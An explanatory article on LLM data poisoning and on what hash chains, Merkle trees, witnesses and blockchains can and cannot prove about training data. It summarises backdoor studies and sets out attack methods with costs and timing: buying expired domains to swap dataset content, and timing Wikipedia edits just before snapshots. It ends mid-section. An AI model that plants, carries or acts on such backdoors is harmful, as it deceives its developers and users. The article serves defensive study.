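# Does tamper-evident record-keeping help against data poisoning in LLM training pipelines?

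## Where poison enters an LLM training pipeline

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models (LLMs) are exposed to it because they learn from more text than anyone can read, much of it written by strangers. For example, someone might post thousands of web comments calling one car maker more reliable than its rival so that future models will repeat the claim, or an employee might slip a few hundred altered files into a company's training set.

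One possible defence is a tamper-evident log, a record in which anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of it can detect a later change or deletion. Developers can log the data they collect and the updates they make to a model, and check later that the record has not changed. How much this helps depends a good deal on where the poison entered and who put it there.

Much of the worry concerns backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word or phrase. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used "James Bond" as an example trigger. They trained models on data that included up to 400 poisoned examples, then tested them on hostile or negative texts that mentioned James Bond, in thirteen tasks not used in training. The models labelled nearly all of these texts as positive.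 Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

Almost every proposal for protecting data involves hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3; a dataset of many terabytes gets a fingerprint of the same length. A digital signature ties a file to a person or organisation. The signer computes it from the file's hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A data supplier might sign the 10,000 question-and-answer pairs it delivers so that the developer can tell if someone swaps one on the way. Neither tool tests the content, so the supplier can sign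 a poisoned file as easily as a clean one.

### Who can reach each stage

To build an LLM, developers collect text from the web, filter it, and pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then fine-tune the model on example conversations, adjust it using human preferences, and release it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that several organisations often share this work, and each handover gives another person access.

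Anyone who can post on a public website can try to get poison into a web crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. In saved copies, they replaced existing comments with their own text, then ran the pages through standard extraction and filtering. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempted insertions would reach the training set, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents there would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting could cover that many. The team posted nothing on live sites, so the real rate could be lower once moderators and spam filters are involved. Online advertisements also let strangers put text on other people's pages,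 but that text does not appear in what the crawler extracts.

An outsider can also take over a source that the developer already uses. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the content it serves. Researchers call this split-view poisoning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, and *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the NSA wrote with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, warns that a malicious editor can make changes just before a snapshot, leaving other editors too little time to undo them before it is taken.

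Filtering removes a lot of text but not all poison, and it is also the stage where insiders become a threat. Filters and rewriting tools produce new files, so the training data is no longer byte for byte what the crawler fetched. An employee who can edit those files or the filtering code can add poison without relying on the crawler to collect it, as can an intruder with the employee's password. The NSA advises developers to protect data against both insiders and intruders from the moment they take it in, and to store each lasting change as a new, documented entry.

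During pretraining, control lies with whoever runs the machines, either the developer's staff or a hired training provider. They could feed the model different data, but they may be able to harm it without doing so. NIST describes an attack in which an adversary manipulates the random numbers used in training to lower the model's accuracy on chosen categories, leaving every training file intact. NIST classes this as model poisoning, meaning direct interference with the model, and regards defence against an adversary who controls the training code as an open problem.

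Fine-tuning data comes in much smaller amounts, and often from people the developer has invited to contribute. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions for this data, which are difficult to vet. Wan and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI used prompts that customers typed into its website, and the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to submit a dataset.

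Preference data consists of human judgements about which of several answers is best. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The judgements may, by design, come from many people. According to NIST, poisoned judgements can plant a trigger that makes the finished model stop refusing requests of any kind.

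Poison can also enter after a model is released. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can fine-tune a backdoor into a copy and distribute that copy. A company that builds on that copy inherits the backdoor, even if it never handled any poisoned data.

Few attacks have been documented so far. NIST lists attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from incoming data after launch, so attackers could reach their training data much more directly than through a web crawl.

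### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because an attacker would have to plant hundreds of millions of tokens to make up even 0.1% of a corpus of hundreds of billions.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the proportion or the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They ran each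 combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, roughly how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant the writing was visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet the attack did not require more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training set, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model.

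Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German on a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these runs in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but they caution that other fitting choices could produce other equations. They also note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, that an attacker might become one, and that few people have studied how practical this would be.

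Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, they are harder to find in a larger training set. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest training set holds about 155 million documents. A reviewer who drew documents at random and recognised poison on sight would have to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. For the 600-million-parameter model's standard training set, the reviewer would have to read about 86,000. An automatic filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would raise about 155,000 false alarms in the largest set. An attacker who expects a filter to catch 90% of poisoned documents can plant 2,500 so that 250 remain.

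The result also weakens the standard advice to add clean data. The NSA suggests adding enough to outnumber the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. In these experiments, mixing twenty times as much clean data with the poison made no clear difference.

It is less certain how far the finding applies to commercial models. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish. The experiments also did not test what Anthropic considers the attacker's main difficulty, getting text into the training set. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further clean pretraining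 slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor, and fine-tuning aimed at the unwanted behaviour nearly eliminated it.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4% in a single run. So clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but for this more demanding behaviour, ten times the 250 documents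 gave the attacker very little success.

In that experiment, larger models retained the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a general preference for one company over another, with no trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The results need not conflict, because the two teams planted different things, but together they make it risky to extrapolate from either to the largest models.

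Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. The defender keeps that advantage only while they still have the data in the form used for training. Record-keeping is meant to preserve the data in that form and let the defender prove that it is unchanged.

### Four questions about a training set

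Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in a released model and goes back to the records. The developer has four questions to ask, and a reassuring answer to one doesn't settle any of the others.

Hashes can show whether anyone changed the data after the developer recorded it. If an insider swaps a file in storage, its hash no longer matches the record. NSA advises developers to check the signed database each time a training run opens it, and to abort the run if the check fails. But the check detects only changes made after the recording. Comments that an outsider planted before the crawl were already in the data when the developer computed the hash, so they will pass every later check. Crawled text also has no earlier version to compare against because, as NSA observes, nobody curated an original that could be hashed.

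A hired training provider may hold a dataset in which every hash matches and still train the model on a different one, or on the same one with 250 documents added. Matching hashes establish only what was on the disk, so they can't show whether the model was trained on that data.

A signature can be used to trace a file to the contractor or university that supplied it, and then to find everything else the same supplier delivered. It helps less when the signer only gathered other people's text. For a poisoned web comment, a record might correctly list Common Crawl as the source, but that doesn't identify who wrote the comment. If someone signs data with a stolen key, the signature points to the wrong supplier.

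Whether the data is harmful matters most to the model's users, but reading the data does not always reveal this. Some of the poisoned examples that Wan and colleagues used had correct labels. One was a lukewarm film review that mentioned James Bond and was correctly labeled positive, so a person checking labels would have had no reason to remove it.

Harm can also depend on what else is in the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists for a user called Michael, and none contained a German word. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A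 reviewer who tested only the 5,000 lists would have judged them safe. The number of poisoned lists does not explain the effect here, since twenty times as many, without the clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

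## How a tamper-evident log works

Checking a file against its recorded hash reveals tampering only if nobody has changed the recorded hash too. An employee who can edit a dataset may also be able to edit the list of hashes stored beside it, so that the altered file passes the check. A tamper-evident log links its entries so that editing any of them changes a single short hash computed from the whole log. Someone outside the company can keep a copy of that hash for comparison.

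### Linking the entries in a chain

Some early work aimed to prove when a document existed. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) modeled their approach on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. They wanted the same protection for digital files, even if the company that stamps the dates is dishonest. In one of their schemes, customers send the company only the hash of a document, so it never sees the text. The company returns a signed certificate containing the date, the customer's hash, and details of the previous customer's request. To backdate a document, the company would have to fit it into a sequence of certificates that other customers already hold.

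In its simplest form, a hash chain computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining data end to end. If someone alters entry 2 in a log of 1,000 entries, h₂ changes, which changes h₃, and so on up to h₁₀₀₀. They can recompute all 999 hashes in an instant, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one, but it will end in a different hash. Anyone who kept the old h₁₀₀₀ can therefore detect the change. If nobody kept it, the chain gives no protection. Haber and Stornetta relied on customers to keep their certificates, and conceded that a dishonest company could still prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust whoever was checking.

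*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a machine that starts out secure and is later hacked. When the log begins, the machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, the machine uses the key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't work backwards to the keys that protected the morning's entries. The attacker can still delete those entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. This protects a company against intruders but does less for its customers, because a dishonest company could keep a copy of the first key and rewrite the log before handing it over.

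### Arranging the hashes in a tree

Hash chains are slow to check, because verifying one old entry means going through everything added since. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one random event was present in a chained log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data. Their design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed about 3 KB.

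Computer scientists call such a structure a Merkle tree, after Ralph Merkle, who had used one for a directory of encryption keys. The hash at the top, the Merkle root, commits to everything below it. This is a tree for seven documents:

```
              root
           /        \
      ABCD            EFG
     /    \          /   \
   AB      CD      EF     |
   / \     / \     / \    |
  A   B   C   D   E   F   G
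  1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

The numbers are the documents, and A to G are their hashes. AB is the hash of A and B joined together, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD, and so on. G has no neighbour to pair with, so it joins EF one level up. This layout follows *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which specifies a system for logging website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* also requires a 0 byte in front of each document and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a document.

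An inclusion proof shows that a document is in the tree. For document 4, it consists of the three hashes C, AB and EFG. The reader hashes document 4 to get D, then combines it with C to get CD, with AB to get ABCD, and with EFG to get a root. If this matches the root the reader already has, document 4 was in the tree. To forge a proof for a document that isn't in the tree, an attacker would need two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.

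Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to an inclusion proof. In a tree of one billion documents, a proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 960 bytes. With a hash chain over the same documents, the reader would need an average of 500 million hashes, or 16 GB.

It is harder to prove that a document is absent. The tree keeps entries in the order they arrived, so anyone checking whether the dataset contains a particular poisoned web page has to search the full list. Crosby and Wallach offer a partial remedy: label each entry and have every node in the tree carry a summary of the labels below it. If the labels were suppliers' names, a developer could hand over everything that one supplier delivered, along with a proof that nothing was missing. However, the proof couldn't reveal whether someone had entered the wrong supplier's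 name.

### Following one change to the root

Suppose an employee adds a sentence to document 4 after the company has published the root. D changes, so CD changes, then ABCD, then the root, while the other hashes stay the same. In a tree of a billion documents, the employee would recompute about 31 hashes, which takes far less than a second. The tree is therefore even easier to rewrite than a chain, and its security depends just as much on somebody else having a copy of the old root.

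An auditor who has a copy of all the old hashes can also find which document changed. The auditor starts at the root, follows the branch whose hash no longer matches the old one, and reaches the altered document in about 30 steps.

In June 2021, a single bit flipped in one hash in Yeti 2022, a log of website certificates run by DigiCert. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) attributes the error to a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The hash belonged to just one of more than 65 million entries, but it had become part of the tree. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explained that the log could not recover because the operator would have had to find an entry whose hash exactly matched the damaged value. The log was retired, though web users noticed nothing.

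The next year, operators of another certificate log identified 370 corrupted entries and were able to retrieve the correct data from a mirror that Google kept, according to the incident report *Oak 2022* (2022). Hashes can help operators find damaged entries, but restoring them requires an intact copy.

### Checking that a log has only grown

A log of training data keeps growing, so its root changes even when nobody tampers with it. Operators therefore publish a signed log head at regular intervals. It contains the time, the number of entries, the root and the operator's signature. The signature prevents the operator from later denying that it published that root.

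A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If the log held four documents yesterday and holds seven today, yesterday's root was ABCD and the proof is EFG. The reader combines ABCD with EFG and should get today's root. If yesterday's log held three documents instead, its root was the hash of AB and C, and the operator supplies C, D, AB and EFG so that the reader can rebuild both roots. If someone had altered document 2 overnight, no set of hashes would produce both roots. For a log of a billion entries, the proof is at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

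Certificate Transparency uses all of this to protect websites. A certificate is an organisation's statement that a site's encryption key is genuine. If the organisation issues one to the wrong person, that person can pose as, for example, a bank. Laurie and colleagues describe the current version of the system in RFC 9162, which replaced RFC 6962. The issuer submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without these promises. The bank, or a monitoring service it hires, reads the new entries and looks for certificates the bank didn't request. If logs have 24 hours to add an entry, an impostor could use a false certificate for up to 48 hours before anyone could find it in a log.

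The logs do not detect false certificates. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody restores. Valsorda also gives an example closer to a training dataset. Google logs the hash of every version of every software package handled by its download service for the Go programming language, and the download tool checks an inclusion proof before it accepts a package. To serve one programmer a doctored package, Google would have to log that package's hash where everyone could see it.

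### Two logs for two audiences

A dishonest operator can get around these checks by keeping two logs. Suppose a developer shows an auditor a log of a clean dataset, but shows the training provider it hired a log in which 250 of the documents are different. Each log grows properly, so it passes every consistency proof. Researchers call this equivocation, and the auditor and the provider can discover it only by comparing the heads they have received. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the developer kept two logs, because the developer signed both.

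Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification does not solve this problem, and that users therefore have to trust each log. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) still lists the problem among Certificate Transparency's weaknesses.

A log that only its owner can see has an extreme form of the same problem, because there is nobody to compare heads with. The owner can change any entry, recompute the 31 hashes and sign the new root. Some proposals for machine learning assume that whoever keeps the log is honest. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes signed records for each stage of a model's development. It assumes that the companies producing datasets and models may cheat, but it trusts the service that keeps the log, which it expects model vendors to run in some cases. These assumptions conflict when the vendor is also the producer.

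Other people can get copies of the heads in several ways. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, because libraries would then preserve it on microfilm. In Crosby and Wallach's design, users pass the heads they receive to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

Newer systems use witnesses, outside parties that countersign heads. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness remembers the last head it signed for a log and signs a new one only if the consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Readers require a minimum number of witness signatures. If they require 10 out of a fixed group of 15, any two heads they accept must share at least five signers, because 10 + 10 − 15 = 5. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting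 heads, so the operator would need at least five dishonest witnesses to maintain two versions of the log. If readers required only 8 of the 15, one dishonest witness might be enough.

The arithmetic assumes that witnesses don't all fail together. A Transparency.dev post describes a network of 15 small devices held by custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. The post calls for more independent organisations to run witnesses.

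In another scheme, Haber and Stornetta kept an operator from choosing friendly witnesses by using the document's hash to pick them at random from all the users. If half the users were dishonest and the scheme required 40 signatures, a cheat would have to try about a trillion versions of the document before one happened to select 40 accomplices.

Witnesses need only the heads and the proofs, so a developer could use witnesses without revealing any training data. Mih (2026) has drafted an internet standard along these lines, in which operators keep their own logs and outsiders check and retain the heads. This stops a developer from rewriting a private log without being noticed, but outsiders still can't tell whether the entries were true.

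### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is also a hash chain, often with a Merkle root in every block. Many computers hold copies of it and follow a shared rule for agreeing on the next block. The copies make the record unlikely to disappear, and the agreement makes equivocation difficult because people who ask different computers should get the same chain.

The drawback is that many computers have to store and check the same entries. Users typically pay a fee for each entry and wait for the network to accept it. Bitcoin, for example, adds a block about every ten minutes, and cautious users wait for several more blocks before relying on an entry. Writing a billion document hashes to such a network one at a time would be impractical, so a developer would publish only the root. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest this for LLM training records in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*. Their prototype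 produces a summary of four hashes, which someone could put on a blockchain with a timestamp, though they leave that step to future work.

A blockchain used this way does roughly the same job as the newspaper in Bayer and colleagues' scheme. It makes most sense when the parties cannot agree on any set of witnesses. A developer, its customers and a regulator can probably agree on witnesses, which would then cost less than a blockchain.

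| Arrangement | Who could change old entries unnoticed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the log and every head | The owner alone | Very little |
| One outsider also keeps the heads | The owner and that outsider together | Sending and checking heads |
| Readers require 10 of 15 witnesses | The owner and at least five witnesses | Finding independent witnesses |
| The owner puts each root on a public blockchain | Whoever can make the network replace its recent blocks | Fees and delays |

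Blockchains and logs are often called immutable, which usually means only that changes to them are detectable. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires hardware that physically cannot overwrite data. On many blockchains, anyone who controls most of the computing power can replace recent blocks, and the participants can also agree to adopt a different history.

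If the blockchain holds only a root, the dataset is on the developer's disks, where an employee can alter or delete it. An altered file no longer matches the root, but if the employee deletes a file, nobody can check its hash. Valsorda's keyserver, which helps people find one another's encryption keys, has a similar weakness. It logs hashes of the keys and stores the keys elsewhere, so outsiders can't tell whether an operator has lost a key or is hiding a malicious one.

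### False, missing and invented entries

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can later hide or modify it undetected. Attackers who control the machine that writes the log can add any entries they like. Schneier and Kelsey describe a hypothetical attacker who waits several hours after the real break-in and then records a fake one, so that investigators trust entries they should not.

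The log's protection also depends on what the developer hashes. Xu and colleagues' training ledger computes the dataset's root from a list of document IDs. Unless each ID is a hash of the document's text, someone could replace a document without changing its ID or the root.

A bank can spot false entries in a Certificate Transparency log because it knows which certificates it ordered. Web text comes with no comparable list of legitimate entries, so a public log would not by itself expose planted comments.

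Missing entries are harder to notice, because an item that nobody submitted leaves no gap in the log. Certificate Transparency addresses this through the browser, which receives the certificate itself and can refuse one that no log has promised to include. People who use an LLM receive only its answers, or at most its weights, so they can't tell whether it learned from an unlogged document and refuse it for that reason.

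Finally, a log provides little evidence about anything that happened before its owner published the first hash. A developer could write a year of daily entries in one afternoon, including an invented training history, and publish the root that evening. The root would prove that the entries existed by then, but not that anyone wrote them on the dates they carry. Bayer and colleagues explain that an author can show a record was made after a certain moment by including something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. A developer who did this every day and published a root every evening would show which day each entry was written. But the entry might still describe something that happened months earlier, or that never happened.

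## Hashing the dataset

For most developers, the first thing to log is the training data. If they have all of it on disk, they can hash every file and publish one Merkle root for the whole collection. But some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and everyone who uses such a list downloads their own copy of the content, perhaps years after the people who made the list looked at it.

### Buying a piece of a dataset

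In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how little it would cost an attacker to exploit that delay through split-view poisoning. They studied ten image datasets of the kind that developers use to train image generators and models that handle both images and text. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. People who compile such datasets leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

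Website owners rent their domain names, and anyone can buy a name once its owner stops paying. If the list pairs the caption "a red apple" with an address on that domain, the buyer can put a photo of a dog there, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets a dog labelled as an apple. The buyer can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

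The team looked up every domain in the datasets four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if every lookup failed. Expired domains had hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for at most $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

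This is more than enough to affect a model. On their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten words and trained a model that matches images to captions. For 60% of the words, the model then gave the picture the attacker's label.

People were still downloading these lists, some of them many years old. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for earlier attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found a domain speculator serving advertisements, but no attack.

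### A hash for every item

The compilers can prevent this by computing a SHA-256 hash of each image when they first collect it and publishing the hash next to the address. The download tool hashes whatever it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. In practice, someone who buys the domain cannot make a different image match. The NSA recommends the same procedure, and also recommends that compilers download the data again from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed.

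The conference reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where standard security protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those protections, and that three more had been released without hashes since they first posted their findings. Of the ten datasets they started with, only FaceScrub and PubFig, two small collections of celebrity faces, came with suitable hashes. Most users of those two were still unprotected, because only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could check the hashes.

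LAION-5B, a successor to LAION-400M with five billion entries, came with hashes, but its compilers had computed them from the text of each image's URL and caption, so someone could replace the image without changing the hash. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B, published SHA-256 hashes of the images.

A hash protects only against changes made after the compilers compute it. If they compute it from a fresh download two years after compiling the dataset, any image an attacker has already swapped gets a valid hash. This is a concern for LAION-400M because nobody had saved the original files, so the researchers could compare later downloads only with numerical summaries of the original images. By April 2022, about five months after the first version they studied, some 175 million images had changed by that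 measure. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious, but that sample can't rule out a few thousand poisoned images among 175 million.

### What strict matching costs

Websites change their images all the time for innocent reasons. They crop them, compress them to save bandwidth or upload a sharper version, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images that they had downloaded in 2018. In 2023 they tried the same addresses again:

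| Conceptual Captions images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online, with the original hash | 1.1 million |
| Online, but changed | 1.8 million |

A tool that enforced the hashes would therefore throw away 62% of the images it could still get, nearly all of them harmless, and keep a third of the original dataset. The maintainers of LAION-400M made checking the hashes optional when they added them. Carlini and colleagues explain that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

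A perceptual hash, such as the one that comes with COYO-700M, is a fingerprint designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when an image still looks the same to a person. A resized photo would therefore pass, but an attacker can exploit this tolerance. A small change to an image moves its fingerprint slightly or not at all, so the attacker can start with the poisoned image and keep adjusting it, in ways that people barely notice, until its fingerprint matches the original's. This doesn't work against SHA-256, because changing one pixel gives an unrelated hash and the attacker can't tell whether a failed attempt was close. Several teams have fooled perceptual hashes, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to them would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

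The compilers could avoid all these losses by distributing the images, but then they would face the storage bills and legal risks that led them to publish addresses instead.

Text datasets for LLMs usually include the text itself. Common Crawl, for example, stores the pages it fetches, so someone who buys a domain today can get text into the next crawl but cannot alter the pages it saved last year.

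### Frontrunning a snapshot

Storing the text still doesn't stop an attacker from editing a Wikipedia article just before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia's operator, Wikimedia, forbids crawling the live site, so developers use its snapshots. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so the attacker needs to know when Wikimedia will copy each article.

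This turned out to be easy to predict. Wikimedia copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, with several programs each working through a range of articles in order. The whole job takes nearly a day, at much the same pace every time, and Wikimedia publishes live statistics on its progress. So the attacker can estimate:

time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of copying last time − start of last snapshot)

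If the program reached an article 9 hours and 40 minutes into the previous snapshot, the attacker would expect it to reach the article at about the same point this time. Wikimedia does not publish when each article is copied, but the researchers could narrow down the time by checking which edits made it into the snapshot. Allowing for errors in both steps, they estimated that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the right moment, on average. They found that about 32% of reversions in 18 months of edit history took longer than an hour.

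An edit made too early gets reverted before the snapshot, and one made too late misses it. Without making any edits themselves, the team estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English articles. They made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed the attacker only one try per article, but they ignored the limits and bans that Wikimedia would impose on anyone making so many edits. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to attack than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

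In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to edit about 3,850 articles to get that many into a snapshot. The attacker would have to make all the edits around the same snapshot, because editors would revert them before the next one. Thousands of similar edits in a day would probably attract attention, although an attacker could improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch.

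Hashing a snapshot does not protect against malicious edits it already contains. If Wikimedia published a hash of the snapshot, every exact copy would match it even though it contains the poisoned articles. An editor who reverts the edit an hour later fixes the live page but not the snapshot, which people may train on for years. The hash can even hinder repairs, since a user who deletes the malicious sentence no longer has a file that matches.

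### Buying time before the hash

Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to give editors more time before the data becomes fixed. In the first, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit made at any given moment would have roughly a 2.5 in 24 chance of being on the page when Wikimedia copied it. By this calculation, about 89.5% of articles would be safe.

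That leaves 10.5% exposed, more than the 6.5% the team thought an attacker could poison without any defence. The two figures aren't comparable, because the team calculated the 6.5% by assuming the worst for the attacker wherever the timing was uncertain. An attacker who could get within an hour of the right moment would succeed more often, perhaps closer to 32% of the time, which is the share of edits that survive that long. Random ordering probably helps, but these numbers don't show by how much. It also relies on the attacker not using new accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

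In the second, Wikimedia would take a snapshot, hold it for a day, and apply any reversions that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, so only a fifth as many would survive. Reversions are limited to trusted moderators because attackers could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. The data would be one day older, which hardly matters for training a language model.

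Neither method works well on articles with few readers, in languages with few moderators, or against edits that look correct to people and are meant to affect only a model. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability when the researchers reported it. If Wikimedia adopted the one-day hold, it should hash the reviewed version. It could also keep a hash of the first version, so that outsiders could check which passages the moderators removed.

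Common Crawl has no moderators and no way to distinguish an attack from an ordinary page update. Carlini et al. and NSA both suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. NSA adds that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it for now. For LLM training, this rule about multiple websites would discard most of the web, because most useful pages appear on only one site.

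### What belongs in the manifest

A manifest lists a dataset's files with the hash of each. It protects only what its author chose to hash, as the compilers of LAION-5B discovered. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes a more complete manifest, though for a sound classifier rather than an LLM. The classifier identifies vehicle types from recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Its dataset has about 9,600 clips, about 260 of them of trucks.

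Dahme changed the labels of 48 trucks to "car" and trained the classifier on the result. It then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack. Because trucks make up less than 3% of the data, misclassifying all of them can lower overall accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, which is easy to miss. The 48 relabeled trucks were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, so the result does not suggest that 48 examples would be enough to affect a large class or a large model.

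To detect such changes, Dahme computes one hash for each clip:

hash = SHA-256(clip ID ‖ label ‖ hash of the audio ‖ hash of the spectrogram)

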